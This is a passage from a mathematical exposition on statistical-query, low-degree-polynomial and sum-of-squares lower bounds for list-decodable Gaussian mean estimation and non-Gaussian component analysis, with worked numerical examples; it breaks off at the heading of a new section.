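When k is fixed and α is very small, however, the lemma's bound is pessimistic but depends on α in the right way. The displacement m is then much larger than k, and the term with the highest power of m determines the size of p. Solving for m with that term alone gives c_k of about 0.25, 0.33 and 0.37 for k = 2, 4 and 6, rising slowly towards 1/2. In the same units the simple caps are 1, 1.32 and 1.57, so the explicit construction is within a factor of about four of the cap. But α = 0.01 is not small enough for this to apply when k = 4. The correction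 on [−1, 1] then works only up to m = 0.37, whereas some other E could hide a displacement of 3.36.

The interval also limits k. The bound permits a displacement of at least 1 only while α(2k)^k stays below a constant, so k can be at most of order log(1/α)/log log(1/α). Widening the interval to a half-width of order √log(1/α) removes the log log(1/α) factor. The Gaussian density is lower at the ends of the wider interval, but the Legendre polynomials, stretched to fit it, are much smaller where the good points lie. For small enough α, the same estimates then let the adversary match a constant multiple of log(1/α) moments at a displacement of √ln(1/α).

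Because E has at most twice the Gaussian density, the pool's chi-squared divergence from N(0, 1) is at most α²·exp(m²) + 4α + 3. This divergence is the average, under N(0, 1), of the squared ratio of the pool's density to the Gaussian density, minus one. For m up to √(2 ln(1/α)), the bound is less than 6, however small α is. For displacements of order α^(−1/k), the divergence can be enormous, which weakened the original hardness theorem for very small α. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) showed that moment matching is enough for statistical-query hardness, whatever the divergence.

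### The general hidden-direction problem

The hard instance for list decoding is one use of a more general construction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, take any distribution A on the line, place it along a secret direction v, and make the data standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. Finding v is a case of non-Gaussian component analysis (NGCA), which signal-processing researchers introduced in 2006 to find interesting directions in high-dimensional data.

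Hardness is easier to prove if the search is turned into a test of whether the data come from N(0, I) or from a hidden-direction distribution with random v. A fast list-decoding algorithm would help with this test. If one of its candidates lies well within distance m of mv, its direction makes a small angle with v. Projecting fresh data onto each candidate's direction would then give a non-Gaussian histogram if the data have a hidden direction, and only Gaussian histograms if they come from N(0, I). So if the test is hard, producing a short and accurate list is hard too.

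Diakonikolas and colleagues consider two natural ways to attack the test, one of which is to compare moments. If A differs noticeably from N(0, 1) in its k-th moment, about d^k averages are enough to detect the difference, so an instance with mismatched low moments would be easy.

The other attack is to project the data onto random directions and hope that one is close to v. Along a direction at angle θ to v, each projected point is cos θ times a draw from A plus sin θ times an independent Gaussian draw, which blurs the features of A. When A matches the first k moments of N(0, 1), the chi-squared divergence of the projection from N(0, 1) is at most (cos θ)²⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ times that of A. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical random direction has cos²θ of about 1/1,000, so with k = 4 the divergence shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The shrinkage would be moderate within 60 degrees of the line through v,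 but fewer than one direction in 10⁶⁰ is that close.

Changing A gives hard instances for other problems. To study mixtures of K Gaussians, Diakonikolas and colleagues make A a mixture of K very narrow Gaussians that agrees with N(0, 1) on the first 2K − 1 moments. In d dimensions, the components are thin, parallel slabs, which they compare to pancakes. For K = 2, A is a slightly blurred version of the fair coin with values +1 and −1.

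They also treat robust estimation when only a small fraction ε of the data are bad. In that case A is close to a Gaussian with a shifted mean, and a polynomial correction hides the shift from the low moments, much as in the list-decoding construction that followed. But the adversary has to delete some good points as well as add bad ones. If it can only add points, a polynomial-time algorithm reaches an error of order ε, which is the best possible. When the good data are a minority, the adversary can add enough bad points to match the moments without deleting any good ones.

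The hidden-direction problem is still a standard test case. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) uses it to study tests that threshold a low-degree polynomial, for which no non-trivial information-computation gap was previously known. However, lattice algorithms can find v in polynomial time when A is discrete, so the problem is not hard for every A that matches many moments.

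## The statistical-query lower bound

The adversary matches the first k moments, which hides the secret direction v from any algorithm that computes only moments up to order k. The statistical-query (SQ) lower bound shows that averaging almost any other function of the data would not help either.

### Learning from averages alone

A statistical query is a function q that assigns each point in d-dimensional space a number between −1 and 1. In the statistical-query (SQ) model, an algorithm submits queries to an oracle instead of seeing data points. For each query, the oracle returns a number within a tolerance τ of the average of q over the data distribution. The algorithm can use earlier answers to choose its next query, but it has to succeed whichever answers the oracle gives within the tolerance. The model doesn't limit computation between queries, so a lower bound concerns only the number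 of queries and their tolerance.

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query (SQ) model for learning Boolean functions from labelled examples. It covers many standard methods because most use the data only through averages. To estimate a covariance matrix, for instance, an algorithm can query the product of each pair of coordinates, cut off at some large value and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Any spectral method can then work on the resulting matrix. Higher moments can be estimated the same way with more queries. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a local search method for fitting mixtures, alternates between estimating the probability that each point belongs to each cluster and recomputing the cluster means. The new means are weighted averages of the points, so an SQ algorithm can compute them too.

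In their work on the hidden-direction problem, Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote that all known approaches in machine learning fit the statistical-query model except Gaussian elimination over finite fields. The lattice algorithms that find v when A is discrete are a later exception.

Anyone with enough samples can simulate the oracle. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of q over n independent samples is within τ of the true average with probability at least 99% once n reaches about 10.6/τ². A tolerance of 0.01 therefore takes about 106,000 samples. If an algorithm fixes a million queries in advance, a single dataset less than four times as large is enough to answer all of them. The number of samples therefore depends mainly on the tolerance, and researchers usually read a required tolerance of τ as a requirement for about 1/τ² samples. This is only a convention, because a proof that SQ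 algorithms need tolerance τ does not show that every algorithm needs 1/τ² samples.

### Many directions with little in common

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. When d = 10,000, the inner product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.01, and the probability that the magnitude exceeds 0.2 is less than 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷. A random collection of 10⁴³ directions therefore probably contains no pair whose inner product exceeds 0.2 in magnitude.

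Each direction v defines a possible data distribution P_v, which follows A along v and a standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. The proof measures how similar P_v and P_w are, for two directions v and w, by their correlation relative to the standard Gaussian N(0, I). Let R_v(x) be the density of P_v at x divided by the density of N(0, I) at x, minus one. The correlation is the average of R_v(x)·R_w(x) when x is drawn from N(0, I).

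Hermite polynomials make this average easy to compute. There is one Hermite polynomial hᵢ of each degree i, scaled so that its mean square under N(0, 1) is 1, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Along the line, the density of A divided by that of N(0, 1) can be written as

1 + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + a₃h₃ + …,

where aᵢ is the average of hᵢ under A. If the first k moments of A match those of N(0, 1), then a₁ to a_k are all zero. The squares of the remaining coefficients add up to the chi-squared divergence of A from N(0, 1), written χ² from here on.

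When x is a standard Gaussian point, the average of hᵢ(v·x)·hᵢ(w·x) is (v·w)ⁱ, and terms of different degrees average to zero. The correlation between P_v and P_w is therefore the sum of aᵢ²(v·w)ⁱ over all degrees i above k, which is at most

|v·w|ᵏ⁺¹ · χ².

With an inner product of 0.2 and no matched moments, this bound is 0.2χ². Matching four moments reduces it to 0.00032χ² because of the same blurring that makes random projections uninformative.

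### How little one query reveals

A query can help find v only if its average under P_v differs from its average under N(0, I) by more than τ. Otherwise the oracle can return the Gaussian average, which is within the tolerance and gives the algorithm no information about v. So the proof has to count the directions that a single query can detect.

Suppose that a query q detects r directions from the nearly perpendicular collection. For each of them, the difference between the two averages equals the average of q·R_v under N(0, I). If we flip signs where necessary so that all r differences are positive, their sum is more than rτ. Because q never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the same sum by the root-mean-square size of the r functions R_v added together, with the same signs. Squaring this combined function gives r terms with average χ² and fewer than r² cross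 terms, each with an average of at most ρ, the largest correlation between two different directions. Therefore r²τ² is less than rχ² + r²ρ, and if τ² is greater than ρ,

r < χ²/(τ² − ρ).

For example, let d = 10,000, k = 4 and χ² = 3. In the collection of 10⁴³ directions, ρ is at most 0.00096. A query with tolerance 0.05 can then detect fewer than 2,000 of them, so an algorithm would need more than 10³⁹ queries to cover the collection.

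Choosing queries adaptively does not help. As long as the oracle returns Gaussian averages, the algorithm receives the same answers it would for clean data, so its queries are the same for every v it has not detected. In the example, a million queries exclude at most two billion of the 10⁴³ directions, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the distribution for any remaining direction from N(0, I).

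Smaller tolerances call for a smaller ρ, so the directions must be closer to perpendicular. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the fact that, for a small constant c, there are 2 to the power Ω(dᶜ) directions whose inner products are all at most d^(c − 1/2). Here Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". Substituting this inner product into the bound on ρ and taking the square root gives the tolerance at which the argument stops working:

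√χ² · d^(−(k+1)(1/4 − c/2)).

An SQ algorithm must use a tolerance of roughly this size or ask exponentially many queries. When c is close to zero, the exponent is close to −(k+1)/4, so each additional matched moment multiplies the number of samples needed to simulate a query by about √d.

The same correlations give a much weaker lower bound for algorithms that can use the samples in any way. For n samples, the bound depends on the average of (1 + correlation)ⁿ over random pairs of directions. Nearly perpendicular pairs contribute about 1 each. Pairs that are close together can contribute an amount exponential in n, but they are so rare that this matters only when n is almost as large as d. Diakonikolas and colleagues deduce that no algorithm can perform the test with fewer than about d^(1 − O(1/k)) samples. The corresponding figure in the SQ model is about d^((k+1)/2), so most of the difficulty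 comes from limited access to the data.

### Why a very long list does not help

The argument so far concerns testing between clean data and data with a hidden direction. One could turn a list-decoding algorithm into such a test by checking each candidate's direction, but Diakonikolas and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was not clear whether any simple reduction of this kind preserves the best bound. Their paper and earlier work on list decoding therefore prove the result directly for the search problem.

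In the earlier proof, success means returning a candidate within m/10 of the true mean mv. Any two directions in the collection have an inner product of at most 1/2, so their means are at least m apart, and a candidate within m/10 of one mean is at least 0.9m from all the others. A list of ℓ candidates can therefore succeed for at most ℓ directions. The number of directions is exponential, so the list misses most of them unless it is exponentially long too.

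The 2024 proof considers all directions instead of a finite collection. After too few queries, nearly all directions remain equally likely. If a candidate is within m/10 of mv, the angle between it and v is at most 5.7 degrees. In 1,000 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10⁹⁹⁹ is that close to any given candidate, so even a list of 10⁹⁰⁰ candidates would almost certainly fail.

Chen and colleagues showed that with unlimited computation, a long enough list can reach any fixed error, and the length needed doesn't grow with d. For large d, the SQ lower bound therefore covers lists that are long enough to contain a good answer. An SQ algorithm fails because it can't determine from its queries which candidates to include.

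### The lower bound for list decoding

Diakonikolas and colleagues combined this argument with their explicit moment-matching construction. They published the resulting theorem at a conference in 2018. The 2017 preprint omits the minus sign in the exponent of d, but the 2024 paper restates the theorem with the correct sign and slightly sharper constants. In that version, k and a constant c between 0 and 1/2 are fixed, α is small enough, and d is greater than k^(3/c). Suppose that an SQ algorithm returns a list that, with probability at least 2/3, includes a candidate within c_k·α^(−1/k) of μ, where c_k is a positive constant that depends on k. Then at least one of the following holds:

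- The algorithm uses a query of tolerance at most exp(O(α^(−2/k))) · Ω(d)^(−(k+1)(1/4 − c/2)).
- It asks at least exp(Ω(dᶜ)) queries.
- Its list has at least exp(Ω(d)) entries.

Apart from the first factor, the required tolerance for k = 4 is about d^(−5/4). For d = 1,000, this is about 0.00018, and simulating a query that accurate takes about 30 million samples. For k = 10, the tolerance is about d^(−11/4), and simulating a query takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ samples for the same d. These figures are for c = 0 and all constants equal to 1.

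The same paper's algorithm reaches error about α^(−1/k) with d^(O(k)) samples, so for fixed k the two exponents agree up to a constant factor. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) therefore presents the theorem as evidence that no efficient algorithm can reach error smaller than order α^(−1/k) with fewer than d^(Ω(k)) samples.

### When the good data are very scarce

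The first factor in the required tolerance comes from √χ² and can make the theorem trivial. All queries take values between −1 and 1, so a tolerance of 1 lets the oracle return 0 every time. If the theorem only requires a tolerance below a number greater than 1, it rules nothing out. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that this happens when α is much smaller than (log d)^(−k/2). For k = 4, this threshold, without constants, is about 2% at d = 1,000 and 0.5% at d = 1,000,000. The theorem would therefore give no information about errors of order α^(−1/4) when an adversary controls 99.9% of the data, even though the problem should get harder as good data become scarcer.

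The chi-squared divergence greatly overestimates what a query can detect here. With α = 0.01 and m = 9, the good points contribute about 10³¹ to χ². Nearly all of this comes from around 18 units from the origin along v, where the density of the good points is tiny but a standard Gaussian's is far smaller. Only about one good point in 10¹⁹ is that far out. A function that takes enormous values there could have very different averages under the two distributions, but a statistical query cannot exceed 1, so the region adds almost nothing to the difference between its averages.

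In 2024, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed the factor by working with the query itself. They first discard the part of A that lies more than B from the origin, where B is slightly less than d^(1/4). This part is at most a fraction (k − 1)!!/Bᵏ of A, because a larger fraction would raise A's k-th moment above its matched value. Since the query is bounded by 1, removing this part changes the query's average by at most a constant times the same fraction, which is roughly d^(−k/4) for fixed k.

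Next they split the query into Hermite polynomials of each degree in all d coordinates, much as Fourier analysis splits a sound into frequencies. The average of the query under P_v is then the sum over degrees i of aᵢTᵢ(v), where aᵢ is the coefficient of the truncated A and Tᵢ(v) depends on how strongly the degree-i part of the query varies along v. The degree-0 term is the average under N(0, I). The terms of degree 1 to k would be zero if the moments still matched exactly, and they remain very small after truncation.

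At higher degrees, aᵢ can grow, but for most directions v, Tᵢ(v) shrinks faster than aᵢ grows. Because A now lies within B of the origin, aᵢ grows no faster than about Bⁱ⁻ᵏ, up to factors that depend on i and k. For a random direction, Tᵢ(v) typically has size at most about (i/d)^(i/4). The product of aᵢ and Tᵢ(v) falls with i because B is below d^(1/4), so the terms near degree k dominate, with size about d^(−k/4). Very high degrees need separate estimates but contribute negligibly.

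An algorithm can make many queries and may find an unusual combination of query and direction, so a bound on the typical size of Tᵢ(v) is not enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues also bound the averages of high powers of Tᵢ(v). These bounds imply that each query detects at most a 2^(−d^(Ω(c))) fraction of all directions, so the oracle can return Gaussian averages as before.

The resulting theorem for list decoding has no factor that grows as α shrinks. For fixed even k and small enough α, an algorithm with error c_k·α^(−1/k) needs a query of tolerance at most about d^(−k/4), exponentially many queries, or an exponentially long list. The exponent k/4 is slightly weaker than the earlier (k+1)/4, but the bound remains useful when α shrinks with d, as it may in crowdsourcing with few reliable workers. The underlying theorem also allows small mismatches in the moments. If these mismatches change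 the average of every polynomial of degree at most k and unit mean square by at most ν, the tolerance in the bound rises by only about ν.

Diakonikolas and colleagues show with an example that the exponent k/4 cannot be much larger in general, even though there are about dᵏ moments of order k. They let A put probability d^(−(k+2)/2) on each of the points ±√d, and use a polynomial correction near zero to restore the first k moments. A single query of tolerance about d^(−(k+2)/4) then distinguishes the data from a Gaussian. The query depends only on the length of x, so it works equally well for every v.

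For k = 4 and d = 10,000, the planted points are 100 units from the origin along v and have a total probability of 2 × 10⁻¹². The query needs a tolerance of order 10⁻⁶, and simulating it at that tolerance takes at least about 10¹² samples. A dataset of that size would typically contain a couple of the planted points, and their unusual length would identify them.

### The exponent at the optimal error

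Neither list-decoding paper works out the exponent for the optimal error, which is of order √log(1/α). The 2024 paper concludes only that an SQ algorithm with an error below every fixed power of 1/α needs super-polynomially many samples. The calculations below derive the exponent from the published theorems and the moment-matching conditions.

Write L for ln(1/α) and set the error c_k·α^(−1/k) in the theorem equal to C√L for some constant C. Taking logarithms gives

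L/k = ½ ln L + ln(C/c_k).

If c_k does not shrink as k grows, as the 2017 moment-matching lemma states, then k is about 2L/ln L for small α. The lemma's proof supports only c_k proportional to 1/k, which gives k of about 2L/(3 ln L). Either way, the required tolerance would be d^(−Ω(log(1/α)/log log(1/α))). The best algorithms use d^(O(log(1/α))) samples, so the exponents would differ by a factor of log log(1/α).

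This substitution also has a logical problem. The list-decoding theorems fix k first and then require α to be small enough for that k, so they do not cover the case where k grows as α shrinks.

The general 2024 theorem avoids both problems. It applies to any A that matches k moments, and k can grow with the problem as long as it stays below a small power of d. An adversary can match k moments whenever m is less than L/√(2k), by the Taylor-series argument for hiding a displacement. To defeat an algorithm with error C√L, the adversary needs m to be slightly larger than C√L, and can therefore match

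k ≈ L/(2C²)

moments. The list argument still works when the error is, say, 90% of m. A candidate that close to mv makes an angle of at most 64 degrees with v, and the fraction of directions within 64 degrees of a given candidate shrinks exponentially with d.

The theorem also has a constant that depends on k, but it is at most about k^(k/2). Multiplying it by d^(−k/4) gives (k²/d)^(k/4), so it does not affect the order of the exponent while k is below a small power of d. An SQ algorithm that achieves the optimal order of error therefore needs a query of tolerance

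d^(−Ω(log(1/α))),

or exponentially many queries, or an exponentially long list. This matches the exponent of the best known algorithms up to a constant factor. The log log(1/α) in the first calculation comes from the particular construction of the bad data and not from the problem itself.

For specific values of α, the eigenvalue condition for hidden displacements gives the largest even k that an adversary can match at a displacement of exactly √ln(1/α). The last column of the table converts a tolerance of d^(−k/4) into a number of samples, ignoring constants.

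| α | √ln(1/α) | Largest even k | Samples to simulate the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2 | d |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 6 | d³ |
| 0.001 | 2.6 | 8 | d⁴ |
| 0.000001 | 3.7 | 14 | d⁷ |

The values of k stay close to ln(1/α), which is 2.3, 4.6, 6.9 and 13.8 for the four rows. At α = 0.1 the bound is not restrictive, since learning even from clean data requires a number of samples proportional to d.

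The gap in sample size appears only when d is large. At α = 0.001 and d = 1,000, the table gives 10¹² samples. This equals d/α³, the order of the number of samples that guarantees the exponential-time search succeeds. At d = 1,000,000, the table gives 10²⁴, while d/α³ is 10¹⁵. The quasi-polynomial expression d^(½ ln(1/α)) equals (1/α)^(½ ln d), so for moderate d it behaves like an ordinary power of 1/α, with an exponent of about 3.5 at d = 1,000. This exponent grows with d, so no fixed polynomial in d and 1/α bounds the expression.

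The calculation extends to a smaller error ε, for which the adversary can match about L²/(2ε²) moments. To achieve that error, an SQ algorithm needs a tolerance of d^(−Ω(log²(1/α)/ε²)), unless it uses exponentially many queries or an exponentially long list. The sample size of Chen and colleagues' high-accuracy algorithm has an exponent of the same order, so no SQ algorithm can reduce the exponent of d by more than a constant factor. For α = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, the adversary can match about 9,600 moments. When d is large enough for the theorem to apply, simulating a query with the required tolerance takes roughly d^4,800 samples.

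## Lower bounds for low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares

A statistical-query algorithm receives only averages over the data distribution, so it cannot compare one data point with another. Algorithms with access to individual samples can make such comparisons, and the statistical-query lower bound leaves open whether this makes list decoding easy. Low-degree polynomials can express many of these comparisons, because one polynomial can multiply coordinates from different points.

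### What a low-degree test can compute

A dataset of n points in d dimensions is a list of nd numbers. A low-degree test evaluates a polynomial of degree at most D in these numbers and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Storing all the coefficients takes space of order (nd)^D, so the degree is a rough measure of running time.

Polynomials of modest degree can reproduce many spectral methods, which look for large eigenvalues of a matrix. Suppose that a symmetric matrix with 1,000 rows has all its eigenvalues between −1 and 1 when the data are clean, and that a hidden structure raises one eigenvalue to 2. The trace of the matrix's 20th power is the sum of the 20th powers of the eigenvalues, so it is at most 1,000 for clean data and more than a million for structured data. If the matrix entries are quadratic in the data, this trace is a polynomial of degree 40. In general, a degree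 of order log d is enough.

Researchers score a polynomial by its advantage, the difference between its averages under the two hypotheses divided by the larger of its two standard deviations. If the advantage is γ, a test with its threshold halfway between the averages has two error probabilities that add up to at most 8/γ², by Chebyshev's inequality. For an advantage of 20, this bound is 2%.

Many papers divide by the standard deviation on clean data only, because the best polynomial then has a simple formula. Let Λ be the likelihood ratio, meaning the density of the whole dataset under the hidden-direction hypothesis, averaged over v, divided by its density under N(0, I). If p has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean data, its average under the hidden-direction hypothesis equals the clean-data average of Λ·p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best p of any degree is Λ − 1, rescaled to have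 variance 1. If p can have degree at most D, the best choice is the low-degree part of Λ − 1, rescaled in the same way. This part is what remains after writing Λ as a combination of Hermite polynomials and deleting the constant and every term above degree D. Its root-mean-square size before rescaling is the largest possible advantage.

Samuel Hopkins proposed in his 2018 doctoral thesis that this number predicts computational hardness. His low-degree conjecture concerns testing problems with enough symmetry and some random noise. Informally, the conjecture is that if the advantage stays bounded as d grows, even for degrees slightly larger than log d, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell the hypotheses apart. The conjecture is unproven, and some versions of it have counterexamples, but the bound on the advantage does not depend on it.

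### Where the hidden direction leaves a trace

For the hidden-direction problem, the advantage depends on the same correlations as the statistical-query bound. For a fixed direction v, the likelihood ratio of a dataset is the product of 1 + R_v(x) over all its points x, where R_v is the density ratio of P_v to N(0, I), minus one. Expanding the product gives one term for each subset of the points. R_v has mean zero under N(0, I), so terms from different subsets are uncorrelated.

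Suppose that a test may combine at most ℓ points in any one term but can apply any function to each point. This class includes every polynomial of total degree ℓ. Its largest squared advantage is

C(n, 1)·M₁ + C(n, 2)·M₂ + … + C(n, ℓ)·M_ℓ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j points out of n. Mⱼ is the average of the j-th power of the correlation between P_v and P_w, for two independent random directions v and w.

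When A matches the first k moments of N(0, 1), this correlation is the sum of aᵢ²(v·w)ⁱ over degrees i above k, where aᵢ is the i-th Hermite coefficient of A. A polynomial therefore has no advantage unless its degree in at least one point exceeds k, however many points it combines.

If k is even, the degree-(k + 1) contribution of single points cancels, because v and −v are equally likely. The leading contribution then comes from pairs of points. In high dimensions, (v·w)²ᵏ⁺² has an average of about (2k + 1)!!/dᵏ⁺¹, so the pair term is roughly

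½n² · a⁴ₖ₊₁ · (2k + 1)!!/dᵏ⁺¹.

It reaches 1 when n is of order d^((k+1)/2). For odd k, single points already contribute at degree k + 1, and the threshold is of the same order.

For k = 2, one polynomial that detects the signal sums (x·y)³, with lower-degree corrections, over all pairs of points x and y. On clean data, each corrected term has mean zero and a typical size of order d^(3/2). A hidden direction with a mismatched third moment adds a constant to the mean of each term. Over about n²/2 pairs, the signal grows like n² and the noise like n·d^(3/2), so the test needs n of order d^(3/2).

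The constants matter at realistic sizes. With k = 4, d = 1,000 and a₅ = 1, d^(5/2) is about 32 million, but the pair term reaches 1 at 1.5 million points, and the contribution from sets of four points reaches 1 at about 450,000. The threshold keeps falling slowly as more points are combined. The general theorem therefore uses a slightly smaller exponent so that it can cover very high degrees.

*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* states that theorem for v drawn from a suitable set of directions. For a small constant c, the advantage is at most 1 as long as ℓ is below d^(c/4) and n is at most about

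d^((k+1)(1/2 − c))/χ²,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of A from N(0, 1). A degree of d^(c/4) is far above log d for large d, so the theorem covers much more than the conjecture asks for.

The theorem also allows k to grow with the problem, provided it stays below a small power of d, so it can be applied at the optimal error in list decoding. For small α, the wider-interval construction of the bad data matches on the order of log(1/α) moments at that error and keeps χ² below 6. Low-degree tests therefore need d^(Ω(log(1/α))) samples to gain a large advantage on this instance, as statistical-query algorithms do.

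### Why queries and polynomials agree

In 2020, Brennan, Bresler, Hopkins, Li and Schramm proved that statistical-query algorithms and low-degree tests have nearly the same power when the testing problem meets certain conditions. According to *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, the hidden-direction problem meets them.

The formula for the advantage makes such a result plausible. Every term in the sum is nonnegative, so if the advantage is at most 1, then C(n, ℓ)·M_ℓ is also at most 1. Since C(n, ℓ) is at least (n/ℓ)^ℓ, the average ℓ-th power of the correlation is at most (ℓ/n)^ℓ. For even ℓ, Markov's inequality then implies that at most one pair of directions in 10^ℓ has a correlation larger than 10ℓ/n in magnitude. With a million samples and ℓ = 20, at most one pair in 10²⁰ has a correlation larger than 0.0002 in magnitude. A single query with a tolerance well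 above √0.0002 ≈ 0.014 can detect only a small share of the directions.

Conversely, if strongly correlated pairs are rare enough, they contribute little to any of the averages Mⱼ, and the advantage stays small. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, used this direction of the equivalence to turn their query bound into a low-degree bound.

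Some condition is necessary because a query can apply any bounded function to a point, including functions that no low-degree polynomial approximates. For example, suppose v is known and A matches the first 1,000 moments of N(0, 1) but is far from it in total variation. Then one query about the projection onto v can distinguish A from a Gaussian, but a polynomial of total degree at most 1,000 has the same average under both hypotheses, so its advantage is zero. Hiding v removes this discrepancy because the degree-i part of the correlation shrinks like |v·w|ⁱ, so very high degrees contribute little.

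For the hidden-direction problem, the exponents agree too. Under the usual convention, the tolerance in the original query theorem corresponds to d^((k+1)(1/2 − c))/χ² samples, which is the threshold in the low-degree theorem. The agreement is reassuring, but it means the two bounds are close to a single piece of evidence.

### From a list of candidates to a test

The low-degree theorem is about a yes-or-no question, but a list-decoding algorithm returns candidate means. The following procedure uses an algorithm that returns good candidates to answer the yes-or-no question.

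1. Split the dataset into two halves and apply a random rotation to all the points in one half.
2. Run the list-decoding algorithm separately on each half.
3. Undo the rotation on the candidates from the rotated half.
4. Report a hidden direction if some candidate from one list points in nearly the same direction as a candidate from the other.

Suppose the data have a hidden direction v and a successful run returns a candidate within m/10 of the true mean mv. The angle between this candidate and v is at most about 5.7 degrees, so if both runs succeed, the two lists contain candidates within 11.5 degrees of each other. If each run succeeds with probability 90%, the test therefore detects the hidden direction with probability at least 80%.

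On clean data, the rotation prevents false alarms. Without it, an algorithm might return the same arbitrary candidates on both halves, which would look like agreement. A standard Gaussian sample has the same distribution after any rotation, so undoing the rotation gives the second list's candidates uniformly random directions, independent of the first list. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction lies within 11.5 degrees of a given one with probability below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰. Two lists of 1,000 candidates form only a million pairs, so a false alarm is practically impossible.

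The procedure doubles the number of samples and the number of runs, and also compares all pairs of candidates. It does not need to examine the shape of A along each candidate's direction, which could be hard to recognise if the candidate is slightly inaccurate. For lists of moderate length, a fast list-decoding algorithm therefore gives a fast test with the same sample size up to a factor of two.

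The resulting test need not be a low-degree polynomial, even if polynomials produced the candidates. The theorem about advantages therefore doesn't directly rule out every list-decoding algorithm built from low-degree polynomials. The argument instead uses the conjecture to rule out polynomial-time tests for a given sample size, which implies that no polynomial-time list-decoding algorithm exists for half that size.

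### Beyond averages and variances

A small advantage rules out only one way of proving that a polynomial test works, so the test may still work for another reason. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* gives a one-dimensional example. Under one hypothesis, a number x equals 0 with probability 99% and is otherwise a standard Gaussian draw. Under the other, x equals 0.001 with probability 99% and is otherwise a standard Gaussian draw. Checking whether x exceeds 0.0005 gives the right answer about 99.5% of the time, but the advantage of the polynomial x is only about 0.01 because the rare Gaussian draws produce a standard deviation of 0.1.

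A polynomial threshold test may use any polynomial of bounded degree and any threshold, and it succeeds if its output is usually right. Wein wrote in a survey that lower bounds for such tests seemed beyond current techniques.

In the 2025 theorem for the hidden-direction problem, the only condition on A is that it matches the first k moments, for even k. The theorem applies when k and the degree of the polynomial are both below a small power of d that depends on a small constant c. With fewer than d^(k(1/4 − c)) samples, the probability that the test reports a hidden direction differs by at most 0.11 between the two hypotheses. If both hypotheses are equally likely, the test is right at most 55.5% of the time.

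The proof uses ideas from research on pseudorandom generators, which produce numbers that simple tests cannot distinguish from truly random ones. It starts with n clean points and replaces them one at a time with points from the hidden-direction distribution. Each replacement must change a test's acceptance probability by much less than 1/n, so that the total change stays small.

A test's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so the proof replaces the test with a smooth function that usually agrees with it. It then expands this function as a Taylor series in the new point's position along v. Because the moments match, the low-order terms agree up to small corrections, which the proof controls separately. Since v is random, the derivative of order t along v typically has relative size about d^(−t/4), so the remainder at order k is about d^(−k/4). This is much less than 1/n when n is well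 below d^(k/4).

The exponent k/4 is about half that of the low-degree bound. For some choices of A, k/4 cannot be improved, because rare extreme points can again be detected by their length. For example, let d = 10,000 and k = 4. A can take the value 30 with probability one in a million and still match the first four moments of N(0, 1). For a Gaussian point, the squared length |x|² has mean 10,000 and standard deviation 141. A point with coordinate 30 along v has a squared length about 900 higher, which is more than six standard deviations. Three million samples contain at least one such point with probability 95%.

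A polynomial can do this search by summing a high even power of |x|² − d over all the points, so that one extreme point dominates the sum. The power must grow like log n, which the degree limit allows. A statistical query for the same event needs a tolerance of about 10⁻⁶, which the usual convention converts into 10¹² samples. The convention overestimates the number of samples needed here because a rare event can be easy to detect when it happens.

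The bad data in the explicit list-decoding construction do not contain isolated points like these, since their density is at most twice the Gaussian density. It is not known whether the threshold for such distributions rises to about d^(k/2). Even with the lower exponent, the theorem gives a substantial gap for list decoding. At α = 0.001, an adversary can match eight moments at a displacement of √ln(1/α), which gives a threshold of about d². At α = 10⁻⁶, the adversary can match 14, and the threshold is about d^3.5. Since k can be proportional to log(1/α), polynomial threshold tests also need d^(Ω(log(1/α))) samples at the optimal order of error.

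### Sum-of-squares programs

Many of the strongest algorithms in robust statistics, including the 2022 algorithm for list decoding, rely on sum-of-squares (SoS) proofs and solve an optimisation problem over the data. Lower bounds for queries and low-degree tests do not generally apply to such convex relaxations, so a separate SoS lower bound is informative even when those bounds are known.

*Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* studies a program whose unknowns are the d coordinates of v. Each squared coordinate must equal 1/d, so v is one of 2^d sign patterns, scaled to length one. For every degree j up to D, the average of the j-th Hermite polynomial over the samples projected onto v must also be within order 1/√n of its average under A, up to logarithmic factors.

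Finding an exact solution could mean trying all the sign patterns. The degree-D SoS relaxation only requires assigning a number to every polynomial of degree at most D in the coordinates of v, as if these numbers were averages over a collection of valid directions. The constant 1 must receive the number 1, a sum of polynomials must receive the sum of their numbers, the constraints on v must hold, and no square of a polynomial may receive a negative number. If no assignment meets these requirements, the dataset provably has no hidden direction of the specified kind.

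The condition on squares is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues, which makes the relaxation a semidefinite program. The degree controls the amount of computation because it determines the size of this matrix. For d = 1,000, the matrix has 500,501 rows if there is one row for each monomial of degree up to two, and about 167 million if the limit is three.

To prove a lower bound, one shows that the program has a valid assignment even when its input is clean Gaussian data with no hidden direction. The program therefore cannot rule out a hidden direction. Data with a hidden direction also admit a valid assignment, so the program cannot distinguish the two cases.

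### Building a false solution

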